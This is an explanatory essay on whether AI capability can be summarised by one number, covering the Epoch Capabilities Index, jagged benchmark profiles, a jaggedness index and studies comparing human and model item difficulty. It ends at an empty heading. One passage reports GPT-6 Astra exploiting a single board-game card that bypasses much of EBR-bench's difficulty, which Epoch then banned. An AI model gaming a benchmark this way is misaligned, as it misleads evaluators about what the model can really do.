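# Uneven AI capability profiles as evidence against one capability dimension

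## What would it mean for AI capability to have one dimension?

An AI model's capability is what it can do, including which questions it can answer correctly, which programs it can write and which puzzles it can solve. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leading model has scores on dozens of them. Forecasters and AI companies often combine those scores into one number and rank models by it. This treats capability as a line, with some models further along it than others. The main reason to doubt that such a line exists is that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder.

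Comparing AI models with people illustrates the difficulty, because a person with the models' scores would be very strange. In August 2026, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) compared the two groups' results. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, the best model scored 94.6% and human experts in the field scored 81.2%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On abstract puzzles that require working out an unstated rule from a few examples, most people score almost perfectly, and the paper's statistical fit places human experts above every model.

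People usually call such a profile "jagged". In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment on AI in professional work, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) described a frontier with some tasks well inside AI's reach and other tasks, seemingly about as difficult, outside it. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solved complex mathematics problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note on the term's history, that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, pointed Karpathy to it within minutes, and that Karpathy allowed that he might have come across it before. Both uses of the word describe unevenness relative to what people consider hard.

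### Tests that rise and fall together

Capability in the single-number sense is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from things it should affect. A pupil's ability in mathematics is also a latent variable, which teachers infer from the pupil's answers.

The inference starts from correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores move together. If a hundred AI models take a coding test and a history test, and the models that code well also tend to know more history, the correlation is positive. It could instead be negative if training forced a trade-off in which every gain in coding reduced knowledge of history. When the scores on all the tests in a collection correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman described it in schoolchildren's results in 1904.

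Spearman's explanation was a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores across tests. In the simplest version, each test has a loading between 0 and 1, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose coding has a loading of 0.9, mathematics 0.8 and history 0.5. Coding and mathematics should correlate at 0.72, coding and history at 0.45, and mathematics and history at 0.40. If mathematics and history correlate at 0.70 instead, one factor with these loadings cannot explain the correlation, and the two tests share something that coding lacks.

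A positive manifold is much weaker evidence than a fit of this kind. When all the correlations in a table are positive, the component that accounts for the most variation must mathematically give every test a positive weight. A positive manifold therefore always yields some sort of general factor. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the variation that factor accounts for, and on whether the residuals, the parts of each model's scores left over after subtracting the factor's prediction, have a pattern.

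### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

A table of correlations works best when everybody sits every test, and AI models do not. Old models rarely have scores on new benchmarks, and nobody bothers to run new models on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by borrowing from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-developed attempt to give each model one number. Its core is one equation:

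$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which is the ECI, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$ on the same scale. The slope $\alpha_b$, which testers call discrimination, sets how steeply the score rises around that difficulty. The fraction is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score approaches 100% when capability is well above difficulty and 0% when it is well below.

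Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
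| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Models can have differently shaped profiles even if capability has only one dimension. All the scores in the table come from one number per model, yet a model at 140 does better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 does better on ARC-AGI. Someone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the weaker model specialises in machine learning and the stronger one in puzzles.

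Every slope is positive, so the model with the higher $C_m$ has the higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty or slope. The formula therefore cannot produce a rank reversal, in which model A beats model B on one test and loses to it on another by more than noise can explain.

A benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, is estimated entirely from AI models' scores, not from human opinion about which test is harder. A benchmark that a child could pass can therefore have a high $D_b$ if AI models score poorly on it.

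No single benchmark stays useful for long, because the curve is flat at both ends. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In that model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% implies an ECI of 176, with an uncertainty of 4 points. Near the top, a large difference in capability changes the score very little, and a few flawed questions can change it by as much.

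### Stitching benchmarks together

The method can place models that took different sets of tests on one scale, provided the sets overlap. In an invented example, an old model scores 80% on a reading test and 20% on a mathematics test. A newer model has never taken the reading test, but it scores 80% on the mathematics test and 20% on a set of research problems. If every slope is 1, the logistic curve puts a model that scores 80% 1.39 units above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 20% 1.39 units below. The old model's scores therefore make the mathematics test 2.77 units harder than the reading test. The two models can be compared only through the mathematics test, where the new model is 1.39 units above the difficulty and the old one is 1.39 below, so the new model is 2.77 units more capable. Its scores also make the research problems 2.77 units harder than the mathematics test.

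The real calculation does this for all the links at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since these do little to link the benchmarks together, and then used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. The fit did not use release dates or computing power. The collection has since grown a little, and Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

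The data do not determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also changes no prediction. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. By November 2026 the highest score was 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. That score is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

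Sources disagree about whether distances on the ECI scale are meaningful. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability* argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of "smarter" as the step from 115 to 130. Both positions can be right. Each extra ECI point adds the same amount, $\alpha_b$, to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark, so the scale is linear in that sense. But equal gains in ECI need not produce equal changes in economic value, scientific output or danger.

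In November 2026 Epoch changed how it fits the equation, but not the equation itself. It now uses a Bayesian calculation instead of searching for one best set of values, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) explains. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and so a better-founded margin of error. The new calculation models the scatter of actual scores around expected ones with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that this choice affects the results. It could do so because, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22.

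A model's ECI also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the models' answers stayed the same. They also say that their own set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very good at its speciality.

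### Three claims that people run together

Forecasters put up with these complications because models reach the top scores on individual benchmarks within years or even months, and tracking a longer trend requires a scale that covers a wider range of capability. Companies have begun to want such a scale too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote for the AI company Anthropic about measures that laboratories could share when setting limits on their own development.

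"AI capability has one dimension" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest version is that one number per model, together with fixed properties of each test, predicts the model's scores apart from noise. This is the single-dimension claim proper. To check it, one can see whether the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, look like random scatter. If the same models keep beating their predictions on the same kinds of test, the number has missed something. Ho and colleagues built on the strict version without believing it. They wrote that it "is of course not the case" that a single number cleanly captures capabilities, but chose the simplest model to see how much it could explain.

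A stronger claim is that the scores rise together because one underlying ability produces them all. Epoch leans towards this claim when it compares the index to an IQ test and describes a "broad, underlying capability". But one number could predict the scores well without a common ability behind them. Among children aged five to twelve, for example, shoe size predicts vocabulary fairly well because both increase with age. Similarly, AI models from different years differ in computing power, training data and technique, and these differences could raise many separate abilities together. Conversely, a single ability might exist even if one number predicted the scores poorly, for example because some developers had trained their models towards particular benchmarks.

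The claim that matters most in practice is that one number is enough for forecasting. A scalar forecast extends the trend of the ECI and predicts particular abilities from its future values. For this to work, the link between the index and each ability has to hold for models that nobody has built yet. A perfect fit to past scores does not guarantee that, because laboratories can change what they train for. The forecast can work without a single underlying ability, as long as the separate abilities keep rising together. Ho and colleagues advised anyone using their index to forecast an individual benchmark to check that extra dimensions are not a major problem on it, and said it might be better to extrapolate from that benchmark's own past scores.

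All three claims concern benchmark scores. *General capability* stresses that a tendency to score well across benchmarks, which the index estimates, is different from capability in the ordinary sense. One dimension could summarize a model's performance on 41 tests but not its performance in office work.

### Three kinds of unevenness

"Jagged" covers several patterns in the data, and they bear on these claims differently.

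A model's performance on the science exam and the abstract puzzles is uneven relative to humans, which makes it hard to put people and machines on one scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to build such a scale and found that no single index could rank most people above many models on puzzles and below them on science. It left eight benchmarks that humans find easy out of its one-dimensional version and used four dimensions for the full set. A scale for AI models alone avoids this problem because it does not include human scores.

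Unevenness between models, however, can produce the rank reversals that the formula excludes. To look for it, Epoch AI computes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs in mathematics like a typical model with a general index of 160, and less well elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, September 2026) reports such a split at the top of the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. If these gaps exceed the noise,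 which is uncertain, no single number per model can reproduce both orderings.

The last kind of unevenness is between domains over time, as when mathematics scores climb quickly while scores in another field barely move. A difference in speed alone is weak evidence against a single dimension, because a steep benchmark rises faster than a shallow one even if capability grows at a constant rate. A change in the relationship between domain scores would be stronger evidence. Suppose a 2024 model and a 2026 model have the same software score, but the 2026 model is reliably much better at mathematics. Then some second quantity has changed, and a forecast of the later model's mathematics score based on the older relationship would have been too low. Epoch's domain indices cannot settle this, because the method scales each of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

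## How uneven are the abilities of current AI models?

During 2026, the best AI models went from almost completely failing some tests that ordinary people pass to scoring close to 100% on them, while other weaknesses remained. Any example of what AI can or cannot do should therefore include the model and the date. Examples from 2024, or even spring 2026, may now be wrong. Nearly all such examples compare models with people, so whether they are evidence against a single capability dimension for models is a separate question.

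### Open problems in mathematics

Current AI models are strongest in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its yearly AI Index, gives the previous year's result as 28 points and a silver. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

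djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for one year was four. Frequency of mention measures fame, which is not quite the same as difficulty, but these were problems that many people had wanted to solve. The results were also not mainly counterexamples, where a single odd case refutes a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of what human mathematicians had achieved over the previous decade.

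Most of this happened very late in the year. In August, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, looked at five older lists of open problems, including Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize problems. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found three problems on those lists solved with AI in 2026, and called the measure crude. The lists differ from djbinder's, so the increase from three to 32 somewhat exaggerates the acceleration.

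On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once, out of about 4,000 it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems it was given, yet no mathematician could have done what it did.

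### Weaknesses that have disappeared

A few years ago people mocked the leading models because they could not reliably multiply two numbers. Models also miscounted the letters in words and, as Karpathy described in 2024, made mistakes such as judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Ethan Mollick, who used Claude Fable 5.2 extensively before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is an experienced user's impression, not a measured error rate, so the model may still make such errors occasionally.

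Results on ARC-AGI-3 are much better documented. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, built this third version from small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The older sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles.

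| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
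| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

In early July, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both sets of static puzzles and under 8% on the games. By mid-November, the leading models from three companies scored over 90% on all three sets. Smaller models such as Inkling 2 Small still did far better on the static puzzles than on the games.

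Part of the jump came from the software around the model. A harness is the program that passes a model its inputs and carries its notes from one step to the next. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With that harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules, and that succeeding at them is not the same as coping with the open-ended real world.

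Learning from experience seemed to be a more persistent weakness. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests it with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game that models are unlikely to have seen in training. A model plays the same opening part of the game repeatedly, may keep notes, and can achieve up to 21 objectives per playthrough. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported no improvement over 30 playthroughs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three stayed far below an expert player's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of "fatigue", the game's version of damage, per round, while the expert took 0.6 and random play results in 3.5. Even a written strategy guide that largely gave away the answers added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

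That finding held for about two months. Since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, the leading models have on average played better than the median person and have occasionally matched the best one, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Astra had learned to exploit a single card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty, a trick the best human player had also used. Epoch still banned the card, because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than the discovery of one weakness in the rules.

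A stronger model may play well from the start, without learning from practice. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares a model's score after eight practice playthroughs with its score in a run that allows no practice. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 have since improved almost as much with practice as people do.

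The size of the models' remaining shortfall relative to people is uncertain. The human figures come from 13 players, mostly acquaintances of the benchmark's creators, and Epoch calculated their gains differently from the models', by comparing each player's first two games with the last two. The players knew that the early games did not count, so they may have tried less hard at first, which would make people look like better learners than they are. An outside audit in July concluded that the models could do better than they did in Epoch's set-up. Both problems would make the models' shortfall look larger than it is.

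Models have had less complete success in other games. In Slay the Spire, another card game, models could barely win some months earlier but now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest (Ou and Chen, 2026, *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*).

### What the best models still do badly

Reading an analogue clock is the most quoted of the remaining weaknesses. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, with 180 clock faces, the best of eleven models read 13.3% correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. The typical human error was three minutes, and the best model's was an hour. To illustrate jagged intelligence, Stanford HAI contrasted a later score of 50.6% with the Olympiad gold medal. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a top score of 66.7% by mid-September 2026, against 90.7% for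 people. The top scorer was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, so the figure may understate what the autumn models can do. Illingworth suspects that the gap narrowed because clock reading had become a benchmark. A clock face has a right answer, and a laboratory can produce as many labelled examples as it likes.

Models also struggle with images in harder material. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, answering 103 of the questions (64%) correctly all three times. GPT-6 Astra did so for 101. Using the tools more did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one percentage point higher. The top score of 64% is low compared with the models' other abilities but not necessarily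 below human level, since most people could not answer these questions.

The strangest profile comes from a robot. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis let language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best and succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, followed by Fable 5.2 with 43, as Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports. Astra was perfect at three of the tasks:

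- playing a given melody on a toy piano
- adding a number on an abacus
- fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor belt brings

But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The success at the piano and the abacus rules out a general inability to control the body as the explanation for these failures.

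Calling this performance subhuman may be misleading, because people load dishwashers with their own hands. A person who had to do it by writing code for three-fingered grippers might also make mistakes. But the models nearly always failed at the task, which matters to anyone who wants a robot for housework.

Some office work also remains difficult. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a tax test in which a model must go through a client's records and notice things the client has overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top score, passing 10.8% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8%. An attempt must earn 95% of the available marks to pass, so work that is mostly right can still fail. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees when tested on Epoch AI's own work.

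According to Mollick, the main gaps in current models' abilities are in taste and judgement. He takes artificial general intelligence to mean an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies and calls it "Jagged AGI". From a single prompt, it worked out how to turn a small light-up keyboard into a games console, apparently without any public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When he asked it to come up with a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students.

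The model had trouble when Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it enjoyable. Its research was sound, and he found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless website for a fifteen-week course, with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. When asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model gave confident interpretations without checking what Auden had said about the poem. It identified none of these problems on its own, but fixed each one within minutes of being told about it.

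Mollick admits that he cannot always tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or a badly specified request. This makes the new gaps much harder to measure than old ones such as misreading a clock, because sensible people can disagree about whether a website is dull. The lack of a clear right answer also gives laboratories less to train on.

### A jaggedness index

Examples cannot show whether one model is more uneven than another, or whether models are becoming less uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a January 2026 paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to calculate unevenness. Because humans are uneven too, the paper measures a model against the human pattern. A model counts as perfectly smooth if it is consistently above or consistently below people by the same amount on every task.

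The calculation begins by turning each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. The standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores vary. On a test with a human average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 80 has a z-score of +2. Extreme values could swamp everything else, so the method clips them at a limit $C$, for example 3:

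$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the human average and standard deviation. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across all $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}$ is their average:

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar{z})^2}$$

Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's models. The tasks are the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 problems, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

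| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME z-score | | | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are about 3.0 apart, which gives 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's are about 1.8 apart, which gives 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and its scores are more even because it improved more on the task where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak. The paper presents this as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Gemini.

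One problem is that the AIME average comes from strong mathematics students, while the puzzle average comes from a more ordinary group. Most adults would solve few of the 15 AIME problems, if any. Measured against typical adults, both models would probably reach the limit of +3 in mathematics, and the index would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect AIME score is a z-score of +2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is +1.57, so a model that never made a mistake would still have an index of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score could rise by about 0.5 in mathematics and 2.6 on the puzzles, so any large improvement was almost bound to make the profile somewhat more even.

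Clipping z-scores at 3 hides differences among the highest scores. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the human mean and standard deviation on that task were both zero, and a proof would have an infinite z-score. After clipping, the proof would count the same as a test score that about one person in 740 reaches, if human scores are normally distributed.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Morris and colleagues suggest drawing them from human cognitive abilities, practical skills or what people use AI for, and each list would give a different index. The best models of November 2026 score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a z-score of +1.50. If one of them also had a perfect AIME score, its index on these two tasks would be 0.50, barely higher than the index of the model that never errs. If loading a dishwasher were added as a third task, with a z-score of −3, the index would rise to 2.4.

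## Does failing easy tasks while passing hard ones refute a single dimension?

People often argue from cases like the dishwasher and the clock face that no single scale can describe AI capability. They reason that anyone who can pass a hard test should also pass an easy one, but AI models pass very hard tests and fail easy ones. The blog post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* makes this argument. Its author asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the model could write computer code and dozens of languages. The author cannot imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with such a profile, and concludes that humans and AI do not fit coherently on a one-dimensional scale.

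When AI models fail easy tasks but pass hard ones, that is fairly good evidence against a single capability scale for both humans and AI. AI models could still share a scale with one another, because "easy" in these examples means easy for people. Difficulty in the ECI is based only on AI models' scores, and reading a clock may be harder for models than answering graduate-level chemistry questions.

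### A worked example

This example uses two invented tests, a science exam and a clock-reading test, that separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. With both slopes set to 1, the formula behind the ECI becomes the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, in which scores depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. The exam has a difficulty of −1 and the clock test has a difficulty of +1, so the clock test is two units harder for AI models. Model A has an ability of 0, one unit above the exam's difficulty and one unit below the clock test's, so it scores 73% on the exam and 27% on the clock test. Model B has an ability of 2 and scores 95% and 73%. The last two columns use the formula in reverse to convert each score into the ability it implies.

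| Test-taker | Exam score | Clock score | Ability implied by exam | Ability implied by clocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 73% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 95% | 73% | 2 | 2 |
| Model C | 95% | 27% | 2 | 0 |
| Model D | 88% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| A person | 27% | 95% | −2 | 4 |

A single capability score for each of A and B fits its results exactly, even though both look jagged to us because they do better on a science exam than on a task for schoolchildren.

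But Model C ties with B on the exam and with A on the clocks, so its ability would have to be both 2 and 0. Changing the slopes would not resolve this contradiction, because two models that tie on one rising curve have the same ability and must tie on the other.

A single ability number per model cannot explain the scores of C and D if higher ability never lowers a score on either test. C beats D on the exam, 95% to 88%, but loses to it on the clocks, 27% to 50%. Without D, the data could still fit a single dimension. If the exam stopped distinguishing between models above a certain ability, and the clocks distinguished only above that point, C could sit between A and B, with a high exam score and a low clock score.

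The reversal also has to be larger than the differences chance would typically produce. A standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between two such scores. With 100 questions per test and independent mistakes, D's 23-point lead on the clocks is more than three standard errors, but C's 7-point lead on the exam is less than two, so a cautious analyst would want a longer exam. With 400 questions, the same 7-point lead would be nearly four standard errors.

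The person in the last row fits the models' scale even less well. Their exam score implies an ability of −2, below every model in the table, and their clock score implies 4, above every model. But people may still have a single scale of their own. If the exam is four units harder than the clocks for people, this person fits on that scale, and so does an abler person who scores 73% on the exam and 99% on the clocks. Two populations can each have one dimension without sharing it, so unevenness relative to humans refutes a common human–AI scale. Only rank reversals between models that are too large to be noise refute a single scale for models, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 may be a real example.

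### Do models and people find the same questions hard?

The example assumes that people and models order tasks differently, which researchers can check by giving both the same questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used four collections of exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. More than 300 medical students had answered each medical question, for example. The paper treated 21 language models, from the small Llama 2 to GPT-5, as another class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for them. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely the two orderings of the questions match, where 1 would mean the same order.

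| | US medical licensing exam | Cambridge English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of questions | 667 | 793 | 1,338 | 1,385 |
| Rank correlation between student and AI difficulty | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| All questions: share that at least 90% of models solve | 75.6% | 35.6% | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| Hardest third for students: share that at least 90% of models solve | 70.4% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 32.2% |
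| Easiest third for students: share that most models fail | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The order of difficulty for students is only weakly related to the order for models. In SAT mathematics, nearly all models solve 54.6% of the questions overall but only 32.2% of those that students find hardest, so questions that are hard for students tend to be harder for models too. In medicine the two shares are 75.6% and 70.4%, so the questions that medical students find hardest are almost as likely as any others to be easy for models. The low correlation in medicine is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly all models answer three-quarters of the questions correctly, which leaves little variation for ranking the questions by difficulty.

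The last row is a problem for the popular argument because these exams contain almost no questions that are easy for students and hard for most models. Nearly all the mismatched questions are hard for students and easy for models. However, the best-known examples of models failing easy tasks involve vision and physical control, which these exams rarely test. The questions are written, and Li and colleagues removed the ones that depended on a figure from the SAT reading and writing set.

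*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) covered far more models but had weaker information about people. It used public results from more than 4,000 models on each of six question sets to estimate how hard each question was for AI, then compared these estimates with indicators of human difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with AI difficulty at 0.49 in school arithmetic problems, but at −0.08 in the competition problems. Some of this mismatch may be due to indicators that measure human difficulty poorly, since a long question isn't necessarily hard for people.

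Kordi and colleagues also tested whether AI difficulty carries over to new models. They sorted the questions into ten groups by fitted difficulty and gave them to models from the Qwen3 family, which they hadn't used in the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. A scale for AI models needs a difficulty order that holds for new models, but that order doesn't have to match the human one.

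Expert judgement predicts what is hard for models little better than school grades do. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between how difficult 2,000 mathematics problems were for 35 models and the problems' ratings on a scale that the competition community uses. Unreliable questions do not explain the disagreement. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), item response models fitted to American pupils predicted the pupils' success rates with correlations close to 1. Language models' chances of answering correctly correlated only weakly with the pupils' results, and the correlation was negative on some fourth-grade history questions.

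A uniform difference in difficulty would not refute a single dimension. If every question were two units easier for models than for people, both could share a scale, and the models would stand two units higher on it. Some of the real difference is uniform. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a Brazilian national exam of 1,031 questions on which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty. But the paper also notes that how well models preserve the human order of difficulty varies widely from subject to subject, and no single shift can correct for that.

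### How people choose the examples

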